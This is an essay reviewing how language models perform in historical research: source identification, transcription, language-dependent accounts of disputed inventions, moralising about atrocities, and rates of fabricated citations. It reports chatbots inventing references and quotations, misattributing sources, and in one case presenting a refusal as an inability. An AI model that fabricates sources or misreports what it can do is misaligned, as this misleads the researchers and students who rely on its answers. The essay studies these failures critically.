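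The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul that mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey. The diary was on microfilm at Cleveland State University. The model predicted that the diary would confirm the identification, and Humphries ordered copies. Its handwriting matched the captions, and the places and dates agreed. On 18 June, Chabot recorded arriving at Fort St. Joseph and wrote "I made a sketch", describing the view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

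This is much better evidence than a plausible answer would have been, because the model named in advance a document that could have proved it wrong, and a person then checked it. The diary, about 162 handwritten pages on life in Canada and the fur trade, is also a find in itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but it did not find the diary, so its answer alone would have given Humphries only a good guess.

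Two people had already done what the model did, though Humphries first wrote that a human would be unlikely to replicate it. Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, contacted Humphries after reading the post. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while working on a museum exhibit, and Zettek had later found the diary as well. They had not published their findings or put them online. Humphries's follow-up, *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), credits them with the discovery.

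Their work disproves the claim about human ability but makes the identification more secure, because two investigations agreed without seeing each other's conclusions. The model could hardly have copied the curators' result, which was not online. Humphries had unknowingly prompted the curators' search by sending Parks Canada the drawing of the fort in January 2023, but did not then know who the artist was.

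Some historians objected that the case does not represent what they do. Humphries replies that it represents at least one type of historical work, since professional public historians had worked on the same question and followed remarkably similar steps. That seems right, but this type of work suits a model because the question has one correct answer, which a single document could confirm. No diary entry will settle why the fur trade declined. One success also does not show how often the model would succeed. To measure that, someone would have to try it on a hundred anonymous sketchbooks, including some whose makers left no diary, and count how often it confidently named the wrong person.

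### Four answers about *Der Giftpilz*

*The Presence of Absence* (Waddington 2026), published eight days before Humphries's post, describes a question that should have been much easier. Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, wanted the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book from 1938. Nazi persecution became more radical during that year, so historians read the book differently depending on whether it came before or after events such as the November pogrom.

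ChatGPT attributed the book to Julius Streicher, who was its publisher. The author was Ernst Hiemer. ChatGPT corrected the error when Waddington pointed it out, and in the same session it cited a reference to the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which Waddington checked and found. In a later session, however, its answer was that Goebbels had never written about the book. In a third session, it provided a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

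ChatGPT sounded equally confident each time, so its tone didn't help distinguish the true lead from the errors. Waddington concludes that only the people who least need the tool can see such failures. That is a fair description of the neo-Nazi edition, which a student might have taken for an ordinary scan, but less so of the author's name, which anyone could check in a library catalogue.

Waddington has recorded other failures across seven chatbots. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and based its analysis on that error. Another system described figures on an antisemitic election poster as idealised "Aryans", when they were hostile caricatures of Jewish politicians. That mistake reverses the poster's argument, and a blind researcher relying on the description could not have noticed it.

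When asked to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a Nuremberg trial exhibit that undergraduates have studied for decades, one chatbot responded that it lacked the capacity. Waddington regards this as a refusal presented as an inability. In June 2025, four leading models omitted Indigenous practices when explaining forest management, and a newer model did the same in March 2026.

Waddington argues that these problems are not "bugs awaiting a patch", because they recur in systems from companies with different data and rules. That recurrence does make a one-off fault unlikely. But the examples come from individual sessions over about two and a half years, with no count of correct answers, so they cannot show whether the failures are becoming rarer. Waddington has also used these tools to build archival databases in days rather than months, and to learn of Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't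 known about.

The entry in Goebbels's diary and the footnote about Chabot were useful because each led a historian to a document. If Waddington had started with the later session, the denial would have given no obvious reason to open the diary.

### Transcription and translation

Language models can now do much of the reading that historians must do before they can argue from their sources. This reading can be slow when the sources are handwritten. Cohen had to read hundreds of letters and notebooks by the mathematician George Boole before developing a thesis about the emotions behind Boole's logic.

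The usual measure of a transcription is its character error rate:

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the model got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number in the correct text. A page of 2,000 characters with 20 mistakes has an error rate of 1%. The measure counts all mistakes equally, though some matter far more than others. Dropping the "k" from "publick" seldom changes anything, but misreading 1808 as 1803 in Frobisher's diary, also a one-character error, would have hidden the clue to the sketchbook.

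How accurately models read historical sources depends on the document. Transkribus' *It Depends, But Now We Can Measure Why* presents a benchmark comparing general language models with specialised tools on eleven sets of material, from fifteenth-century manuscripts to twentieth-century personnel cards. Accuracy can also vary within one collection. RCpedia's *LLM benchmarks for researchers* (2026), a Stanford University guide, warns that a model may read one document perfectly and fail on others because the layout, type size or image quality changes. The guide gives the example of television listings in old newspapers, where the day a listing covers is fairly easy to find, but finding the first programme in the grid means reading tiny, blurred print. Researchers therefore need to test a model on a representative sample of their own documents.

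Language models also make mistakes that are hard to spot. Where the ink is faint, a model may supply a likely word that looks as convincing as the rest of the transcription. It may also modernise spelling without marking the change, writing "show" and "clothes" where a clerk wrote "shew" and "cloaths", because the modern forms are far more common in its training text. Most readers would not mind, but a historian trying to tell two clerks apart by their spelling would lose the evidence.

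Changes in meaning do more damage. In an eighteenth-century letter, "he wants courage" usually means that he lacks it, and a translation that says he wishes for courage misreports the writer's opinion. This mistake may not affect the character error rate, since the English transcription can be perfect. Gao and colleagues found that most models could not tell how the meaning of a Chinese term had changed between periods. When their historians tried using models to help draft the reference answers, the models also did badly at supplying the grammatical subjects that ancient Chinese texts leave out. An English translation usually needs a subject, so a model that picks the wrong official can misreport who gave an order.

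A model's knowledge of history can help it read historical documents. FromThePage, a transcription platform, gave Gemini a page with no information about its origin. Gemini connected the page with the North-West Rebellion of 1885 in Canada, based on names such as "Batoche" and "Fish Creek" and the words "Rebel" and "Battle". Such knowledge can settle a doubtful reading of a place name. It could also lead a model to misread an unusual name as a famous one, a serious risk when the document records something that historians did not already know.

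Account books offer a better check, because the numbers have to agree with one another. Humphries gave GPT-6.2 Astra an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook and 353 images of the original. Over a few hours, the model compared quantities, prices, subtotals and account totals, and corrected the transcription where they did not agree. Humphries had tried the same job with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and neither was as thorough.

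The check works because a misread figure usually makes the arithmetic wrong. Suppose the transcription lists six yards of cloth at 4 shillings and 8 pence a yard, for a total of 1 pound 7 shillings. There are 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound, so six yards at that price would come to 1 pound 8 shillings. At 4 shillings and 6 pence a yard, they come to exactly 1 pound 7 shillings, so the model should look at the image again to see whether the 8 is really a 6.

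Arithmetic can't show whether the buyer's name is right, however, or whether the cloth was linen or wool. Clerks also made mistakes. If the page really has an 8, a model that changes it to make the sum work has falsified the source. It is safer to transcribe the 8 and note that the total doesn't match.

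## Whose version of the past does a model give?

An accurate answer can still favour one group's past, because any answer leaves most things out. A chatbot asked in English who invented the radio will almost certainly mention the Italian Guglielmo Marconi. If asked in Russian, it will also mention Marconi, and very likely Alexander Popov as well. Both answers may be accurate. What a model includes depends on what people wrote down, which of those records somebody digitised, which languages dominate the training text, and what the developer rewarded in later training.

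### How a group's past drops out

Many groups left few records of their own. A plantation's account book may record the price of an enslaved woman but not what she thought of the man who bought her. Historians try to compensate with court testimony, archaeology and interviews with descendants, but a model trained mostly on published text gets little of this evidence unless somebody has written it up.

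Papers that haven't been digitised affect a model only through the books and articles that quote them. Shur-Ofry (2025), in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, identifies copyright as one reason papers go unscanned. It lasts so long that it can stop museums and archives from scanning material that is several generations old. That material may stay in a file drawer, and the accounts that depend on it become marginal in collective memory. Money probably matters as well, since an archive with a small budget has good reason to scan its most requested collections first.

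Training text also contains far more of some languages than others. Developers rarely publish the proportions, so Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, use estimates for the web as a rough guide. English accounts for 20.42% of web content, French 3.05%, Ukrainian 0.44% and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, 0.12%. The researchers asked five models, in English and in one other relevant language, about deniers' claims concerning four mass atrocities. The models were generally accurate on the Holocaust, but on the Cambodian genocide they were inconsistent and more likely to go along with a denier's framing. The amount of text may not fully explain the difference, because scholars have also disagreed more about Cambodia.

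The gap in knowledge may be closing for better-documented countries. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) tested eight models on the history paper of Poland's school-leaving exam. Six did worse on Polish than on global history, by 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points, but the difference was negligible for the best two. The overall leaders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 96%, while human candidates averaged 44%. However, there is far more text online in Polish than in Khmer, and even when a model is accurate about a country's history, its answers still put some things ahead of others.

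The developer's later adjustments affect that choice. If raters reward the answer that most of them find acceptable, unusual answers become rarer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models and found that they converge. It cites earlier research in which training on human ratings made a model's output less varied, and other work suggesting that fine-tuning amplifies existing convergence. All of this can happen without anyone intending a bias, but a government or an owner could also use the same adjustments to impose an account of the past deliberately.

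### Twenty-one disputed inventions

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how the language of a question changes a model's account. The researchers chose 21 inventions and discoveries with more than one documented claimant, from movable type to insulin, and wrote questions about them in twelve languages. Some questions were open, such as "Who invented the radio?" Others gave two claimants to choose between. In June 2026 the researchers put each of 1,380 questions to eleven models five times and analysed 75,896 answers.

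In 60.5% of the answers, the models presented the credit as disputed. In another 34.9%, they put one claimant first but mentioned a rival or noted that credit varies. Only 4.6% named a single claimant as settled fact. That last figure makes the models look better than they are, because more than four-fifths of the questions had already named two claimants. When the question was open, 11.2% of answers gave only one name. The rate also varied by invention. It was 23.6% for insulin, where Canada's Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, and under 1% for the radio.

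Guey and colleagues matched each claimant to the main language of the country that makes the claim. For the radio, they found the following:

| Claimant | Matched language | Named in answers in that language | Named in answers in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guglielmo Marconi | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Alexander Popov | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Nikola Tesla | English | 72% | 71% |
| Roberto Landell de Moura | Portuguese | 56% | 51% |
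| Jagadish Chandra Bose | Hindi | 36% | 29% |

The percentages measure how often answers mention a person, and an answer that mentions someone doesn't necessarily credit him with the invention. Popov's name appears in 85% of the Russian answers, 37 points more than in other languages, but nearly all of those answers also name Marconi.

Asking in the claimant's own language made less difference for other claimants. Bi Sheng, who made movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, was named in 98% of answers when the question was in Chinese, up from 79%. For the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, the share rose from 66% to 81% in Portuguese. The Wright brothers, Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton were named in at least 98% of answers whatever the language, so their share could hardly rise. A few lesser-known claimants were named no more often in their own language. Paulescu,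 for example, appeared in 68% of Romanian answers about insulin and 69% of those in other languages.

Across all 49 claimants, the odds that an answer named a person were 1.80 times as high when the question was in that person's matched language (margin of error 1.33 to 2.43). This estimate adjusts for the length of the answer, the claimant's prominence and how much the home country commemorates them. An increase of this size would take a claimant named in 50% of answers to 64%, and one named in 90% to 94%. The average gain was only 6.3 percentage points because the models named many claimants nearly every time. Popov's gain was the largest in the study. For open questions alone, the odds were 3.01 times as high, so language matters more when the user supplies no names.

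The cause is less clear. Guey and colleagues counted eight kinds of official commemoration, such as stamps, statues and national holidays. Popov has all eight, including an annual Radio Day, and the language effect was stronger for people with more kinds. But Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to movable type who has none, gained 11 points in Korean. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language also explained hardly any of the effect. The most likely cause is the wider body of news, schoolbooks and other writing in each language, which the researchers could not measure.

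Two language models coded the answers and agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who an answer named. No human coders checked them, and both models could have made the same mistakes. The models being tested replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked in Russian from the effect of writing in Russian, where Popov's name may be more likely to come next. The reader gets the same answer in either case.

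Small differences deserve little weight. Magnetic resonance imaging served as a control because its three main claimants are all matched to English, so there is no rival national language. Two of them still appeared about 4 points more often in English. The matching of claimants to languages is also rough in places. Bose was Bengali, but the researchers matched him to Hindi and asked no questions in Bengali, so his 7-point gain may understate the effect. Nine of the twelve languages are European, and several of the eleven models were small, cheap ones.

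### One memory or several?

The computational social scientist Taha Yasseri argues in *The Memory Machine* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that widespread use of language models will standardise collective memory. Models tend to repeat whichever account dominates their training text. People then publish the output, developers train new models on it, and that account becomes even more dominant. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes the same cycle for writing and reasoning in general.

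Yasseri adds that readers who repeatedly see the same claim may think many independent sources support it, when it has only one origin. People who remember events differently may then keep quiet for fear of being alone in their view, which makes the agreement look even more complete. He contrasts this with Wikipedia, where rival accounts can coexist and anyone can inspect the editing.

When asked about inventions, the models kept several national versions available and usually acknowledged the dispute. This counts against the simplest form of this argument, in which everybody ends up with one account. On politically charged subjects, the versions can differ more. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compared answers in different languages with the most common answer overall. Answers in all the languages agreed almost perfectly on the Holocaust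 in Romania. But on a statement about the population of Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War, the agreement score for Hungarian was 0.38. On a statement about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, the score for Russian was 0.15. A low score means only that the answers differed from the most common one, which could itself be wrong.

Yet Guey and colleagues also found, as Yasseri would expect, that Marconi, Bell and the Wright brothers appear in nearly every answer in every language, with local figures added to that common core. An English speaker who knows no other language is the least likely to find out what is missing. The national versions may themselves be fairly uniform, because the language effect did not depend on any single model. They also follow language rather than community, so a Latvian or a Kazakh who asks in Russian will presumably get the Russian-language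 version, whatever their family remembers.

Having access to several models may help a little. Shur-Ofry describes an experiment in which models asked about prominent historical figures tended to name the same few, such as Lincoln and Darwin, and their answers varied less than people's. Pooling several models' answers about the nineteenth century added Florence Nightingale, Marie Curie and others. But if 105 models tend to give the same one-word answers, a user gains less from consulting a second or third than the number of available models would suggest.

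The feedback loop remains a prediction. Testing it would mean asking several generations of models the same questions, but the audit of inventions covers only one month. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of AI from older pressures. *Collective Memory in the Digital Age* (2022) describes how, around the start of this century, states began to adopt the same norms of remembrance, such as a "duty to remember" and justice for victims.

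### The schoolgirl's diary

In August 1944 Setsuko S., a sixteen-year-old Japanese schoolgirl, wrote in her diary about the Battle of Saipan, which had ended more than a month earlier. She had moved to the countryside as an evacuee and also worked in an aircraft factory. She had read a newspaper story about Japanese civilians who killed themselves as the island fell. The story had reached Japan through the American press, and Japanese papers had exaggerated it. Setsuko ended her entry hoping to become a woman "no weaker than" those who had died.

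In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Jordan Sand (2026), a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, describes asking three chatbots what a diarist named Setsuko wrote about Saipan. Sand had translated the entry for students. Setsuko's family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online. Gemini Pro wrongly described Setsuko as a typist on Saipan and began her diary with a line from a soldier's diary that is widely quoted online. It also said she moved from pride to disillusionment. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek replied, correctly, that it knew of no verifiable public sources for the diary.

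Sand calls this a lowest common denominator problem, in which chatbots rely on the most popular sources and eliminate minority voices. Most English text that connects Japan with Saipan concerns the battle, so Gemini put the diarist there. Its version is also easier for a modern reader to sympathise with, because the invented Setsuko sees that the war is futile, while the real one resolves to be worthy of the dead. The diary is valuable as evidence of how propaganda reached a teenager far from the fighting, and a student given the invented version would miss this.

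Asking three chatbots one question can't show how often this happens. DeepSeek declined to answer, which suggests that invention is avoidable, but declining doesn't recover what the diary said. School diaries were common in wartime Japan, but publishers neglected such sources long before chatbots existed, and few have appeared in print.

Even when a model is given the source document, its answer may leave out important parts of a person's experience. The historian Jan Burzlaff asked ChatGPT to summarise the experiences of Holocaust survivors, and the publisher's release, *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, reports that the summaries missed intimate and vital details. Any summary loses detail, so a fair test would compare ChatGPT's summaries with a historian's summaries of the same length.

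The study of inventions doesn't answer Sand's objection. Popov is commemorated with a public holiday, statues and a great deal of Russian text, much of it the legacy of a Soviet campaign to establish him as the inventor of radio. A model can therefore give both a Russian and an Italian version of the same event and still include nothing from people in either country whose words no institution promoted.

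### Moral lessons added to atrocities

Chatbots often end an account of a massacre with a moral. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, led by Todd Presner, calls the result "Holocaust vibe" in its contribution to Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*. The group found that models often get the facts of well-documented events right, but add stock phrases such as "beacon of hope" and turn atrocities into stories of resilience. Most of the people the Nazis sent to Treblinka died within hours of arriving, so an uplifting ending can mislead by giving more weight to the experience of the few who survived.

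Some moral language may be justified, since a reader who asks a denier's question may need to see the denial rejected plainly. In the 2023 audit of answers about wartime Ukraine, ChatGPT's output included a warning against blaming a whole nationality for what "a few collaborators" had done. The warning is right about collective guilt, but "a few" supports the moral point by understating the facts, because many thousands of local men served in police units under German command.

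The same audit, by Makhortykh and colleagues, found that the moralising was inconsistent. Google's Bard added it to more than 80% of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, but only about a quarter as often in Russian. Bing Chat added it to more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians and to none of its English ones. Someone comparing the answers could conclude that one group's suffering mattered more, when the difference came from the product and the language. The researchers did not test how readers reacted, and some of the variation may be chance.

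Newer models still vary by language, at least outside history. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model reasoned about a simulated nuclear launch from a position of overwhelming advantage. It used moral vocabulary in 43% of runs in English, 80% in Japanese and 93% in French. The researchers drew up their list of moral words after reading the output, so the exact figures are exploratory.

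Adding the same moral to every account of an atrocity would be consistent, but it would also make very different events sound alike. A better rule would be to convey the gravity of each event through details, such as who gave the order and what a survivor said about the day, and to add an explicit judgement when a question invites denial or justification.

### Where models widen the account

A chatbot may still tell many readers more than they would otherwise have learned. About 79% of answers in languages other than Chinese mentioned Bi Sheng. Jost Bürgi, a Swiss clockmaker who developed logarithms independently of John Napier, appeared in 88% of answers in languages other than German, even though Guey and colleagues found no official commemoration of him. A schoolbook that credits only Napier leaves Bürgi out. Naming a rival claimant in the question also cut the share of single-name answers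 to 3.1%. Users who don't know of a rival can still ask who else has a claim and which countries support it.

Translation could help with the sources that Sand worries about. If Setsuko's family agreed to share the diary, a model could draft a transcription and an English version for a historian to correct, and the corrected text could go online with its origin stated. Models that can read old handwriting make this feasible for thousands of similar diaries that no publisher would pay to translate. Despite the criticisms above, Presner also thinks AI could make historical knowledge more accessible. *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant* (Brenner, 2026) reports that he considers facial recognition promising because it can identify people in historical photographs.

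### A fair answer about the radio

A fair answer would first explain what "invented" could mean. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in the late 1880s, and Oliver Lodge used them to send signals over a short distance in 1894. Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg on 7 May 1895 (25 April in the Russian calendar of the time). Marconi applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896, then built a practical system and a business. So Marconi has the strongest claim to the first commercially successful radio system, but he did not discover the waves or make the first receiver.

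The answer should also say how strong the evidence is for each claim, since treating all claimants as equal would also mislead. Popov's 1895 demonstration is well documented. The claim that he sent a message in words in March 1896, before Marconi's patent application, depends largely on recollections from decades later. A longer answer would also cover Bose's experiments in Calcutta, Tesla's work on tuned circuits and Landell de Moura's attempts to transmit speech in Brazil, with a date and a source for each.

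Finally, it would explain why the reader may have learned something different at school. In 1945 the Soviet Union declared 7 May Radio Day, and Italy honours Marconi. A Russian reader might reasonably get more detail about Popov, and an Italian reader more about Marconi, but the dates and the judgement of the evidence should be the same in both languages.

Some disputes also require an answer that goes beyond "who". Korea's claim in the history of printing centres on the *Jikji*, a Buddhist book printed with movable metal type in 1377, and on Cheongju, the city where it was made. A model that names only inventors will omit this claim in any language.

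## How often do models invent or misattribute sources?

In tests published in 2026, language models made up between 7% of their references (ChatGPT-5 answering medical questions) and 95% (a Tencent model listing computer science papers). Chatbots that search the web usually link to a real page, but the page may not support the claim. No published test of references seems to cover the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The largest tests cover science, medicine and current news rather than history.

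### Five kinds of error

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work or archival document that does not exist. For example, a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched the main bibliographic databases for this article and did not find it. Because the names are generic and the journal sounds plausible, they believe a language model wrote the reference. A reader can detect such a reference by searching for the title and then checking the journal's issues for that year. This works less well for archival documents, since many archives have no complete online catalogue.

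A reference can also point to a real work but give the wrong author, date or identifier. ChatGPT, for example, credited *Der Giftpilz* to its publisher, a mistake that a reader can catch by checking a library catalogue. PubMed, the main database of medical research, gives each article a number. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) found numbers that were off by a single digit or belonged to another article in the same journal. Wrong numbers are easier to miss, because a reader who searches for the title will find the real article and may never compare the other details.

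Sometimes every detail of the reference is right, but the source does not support the claim. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives an example from Lithuania. When journalists there asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini answered that those on Canada and Mexico covered "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items", and cited the White House. The White House page presents the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Because the link works and the page mentions both tariffs and fentanyl, readers will notice the error only if they compare the passage with the claim.

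Models can also attribute a real quotation to the wrong person. In the same study, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, said those words, and the article ChatGPT cited attributes them to her. Searching for the phrase makes this error look more credible, because the results show that somebody said it.

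Finally, a model may invent the quotation. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, quoted a council spokesperson on measures to support affected staff. The BBC's journalists could not find the words in the cited article or anywhere else. A reader can expose an invented quotation in seconds by searching the linked page, but without a working link they would have to rule out every speech and interview the person ever gave.

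A model can also alter a real quotation. The leader of the refuse collectors' union spoke of "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted this as "drastic pay reductions". The facts are much the same, but a historian studying how unions talked about the dispute would miss the most telling word, "savage".

Most readers will not check sources closely. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Asking a chatbot to check the sources has not been reliable either. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references each, half of them valid, with web search switched on. On average the models judged 38% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

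### Tests of reference lists since 2023

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short student papers in April 2023. The subjects included the purpose of Stonehenge and the origins of the idea of purgatory. The researchers then looked for all 636 references in databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

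Both models are obsolete, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still instructive. Nearly all of the invented articles named a real journal, so recognising the journal did not show that an article was real. GPT-4 invented only 8% of the books it cited but 70% of the chapters in edited books, although it cited just 23 chapters. Historians publish much of their work in such chapters. Of GPT-4's real references, 24% had an error in a detail such as the year or the page numbers, so about 62% of all its references were both real and correct.

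Two studies of GPT-4o reported very different error rates. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, published in November 2025, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health, and 19.9% of its 176 references did not exist. In *Hallucitation in scientific writing*, which covered librarianship, 51.8% of GPT-4o's references were false or non-existent, compared with 42.9% for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's errors were often subtler, such as giving the wrong journal for an article.

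Xu and colleagues then ran a much larger test on 13 models, nearly all from 2025. They asked the models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science, and a program compared each title with titles in databases and on the web. The program counted how many single-character changes would turn one title into the other and converted that count into a similarity score, where 1 means identical. It classed a reference as invalid if no real title scored above 0.9, which allows a difference of about one or two words in a long title.

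Half of the roughly 332,000 references that the program could read were marked invalid. DeepSeek's model had the lowest rate, 14%, followed by GLM-4.5 with 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 22%. The rate was 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers checked 400 of the references marked invalid by hand and confirmed that 392 were. But the program checked only titles, so a real title with the wrong author or year passed as valid.

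Xu and colleagues also found that when they repeated a request, real references recurred more consistently than invented ones. Asking for the same list twice is therefore a rough way to spot invented references, although a model could well repeat one.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, set an easier task. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which could search the web, the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete bibliography entry for each. The models got 83.6% of the details right across nine categories, including year, journal and page numbers, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every detail.

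Most of these errors were far less harmful than an invented work. The models left out 10.1% of the details and made up 1.8%. Of the 1,372 entries with at least one error, only 14 had three or more details from a different source. Errors in the author, journal and year tended to occur together, so a reader who finds those three correct can be fairly confident that the entry describes the right paper, even if the issue number is wrong.

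In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references, while documents generated without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims about concepts. An average of nine documents per system is too few to be sure of the pattern, but it is plausible, because a model that must supply ten references and can produce only six real ones is likely to guess the rest.

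Bernstein and colleagues tested the paid version of ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026. They turned 70 recommendations from American guidelines on bone and joint care into questions, and five medical students each asked the chatbot all of them. Of the 2,736 references in the answers, 7.1% were fabricated and 49.3% were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no errors. The researchers counted works missing from PubMed as fabricated, so the 7.1% may include some real works. They did not check whether the works supported the medical claims.

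### Why the rates differ so much

OpenAI's GPT-5 took part in three of these tests, under somewhat different settings, and its failure rate depended heavily on the task and on what counted as a failure:

| Test | Task | Web search | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List papers in a field | On in some runs | No real work with a closely matching title | 51% of references |
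| Bernstein and colleagues | Support a medical answer | Available | Work not found in PubMed | 7% of references |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Support a medical answer | Available | Any of seven details wrong | 51% of references |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Complete the entry for a named paper | On | Any of nine details wrong or missing | 54% of entries |

The two middle rows describe the same references, but their results differ because they define an error differently. A strict definition suits a librarian who wants a clean bibliography, while a reader mainly needs to know whether the work exists. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, separate these questions by sorting references into valid, partially valid and hallucinated. If more studies did this, readers could more easily tell whether GPT-4o's rates of 20% and 52% differ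 because of the subjects or the definitions.

Differences in the task explain much of the remaining variation between the tests. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references, so a model that ran out of papers it knew couldn't list fewer without breaking the instructions. ChatGPT-5 could choose how many works to cite in its medical answers, and cited between 3 and 18. In the third test, the user supplied a real title.

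Models make more errors when they cite obscure works, as they do with other rare facts. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the models got 92.7% of the details right for frequently cited papers, 82% for rarely cited papers, and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. In Xu and colleagues' test, the share of invalid references, averaged across models, ranged from 29% in the study of computation and language to 80% in digital libraries. An article about a strike in one small town probably resembles the rarely cited papers, and a letter in an archive box should be even harder to cite correctly.

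Web search does not reliably prevent these errors. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect when they switched it on. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, all three models ran searches for more than 97% of the newest papers, but Gemini 3 Flash got 83% of the details right, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 web pages per entry and Gemini only eight, so the amount of searching doesn't explain Gemini's lead. A model may find the right paper and then fill in the page numbers from its training, but the companies' software does not show whether a given detail came from the search or from training.

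Rates also depend on which answers researchers include and whether they assess single references or whole lists. GPT-4's 24% error rate in 2023 applied only to references that were real. In Xu and colleagues' test, a ByteDance model's 79% rate covers only its readable output, which it produced less than half the time. About half of ChatGPT-5's medical references had no errors, but 92% of its reference lists contained at least one.

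### Links that do not support the claim

The EBU and BBC study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked them 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of all answers.

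Gemini accounts for much of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The category includes answers with no source at all as well as misattribution. Of Gemini's answers, 42% had no link to a specific page, and they often attributed information to a broadcaster without linking to it. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

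The raters knew their own coverage well, which helps them spot a misused article. But their employers have a stake in the result, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time. This may have made some raters stricter, although the study's examples generally hold up.

Journalists at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, described many of the links as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support it. When the Flemish broadcaster VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico had become the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three, and one of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Some links were dead, and Norway's NRK worried that, on polarising subjects, a dead link to its website could suggest it had quietly removed an article.

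Perplexity made a different mistake in Georgia. It found nothing on a broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Historians sometimes treat the absence of a mention as evidence, as Valla did about the Donation of Constantine. But he had good reason to expect a mention of such an enormous gift, whereas a broadcaster may not have covered a story.

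The BBC had run a similar test on its own news in December 2024. In the six months between the tests, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37%. The share with sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison may understate the progress, because the first test used paid versions of three of the chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) argues that the citation problem its researchers had identified a year earlier is not improving, but it bases this on the spread of invented quotations and references rather than a new test.

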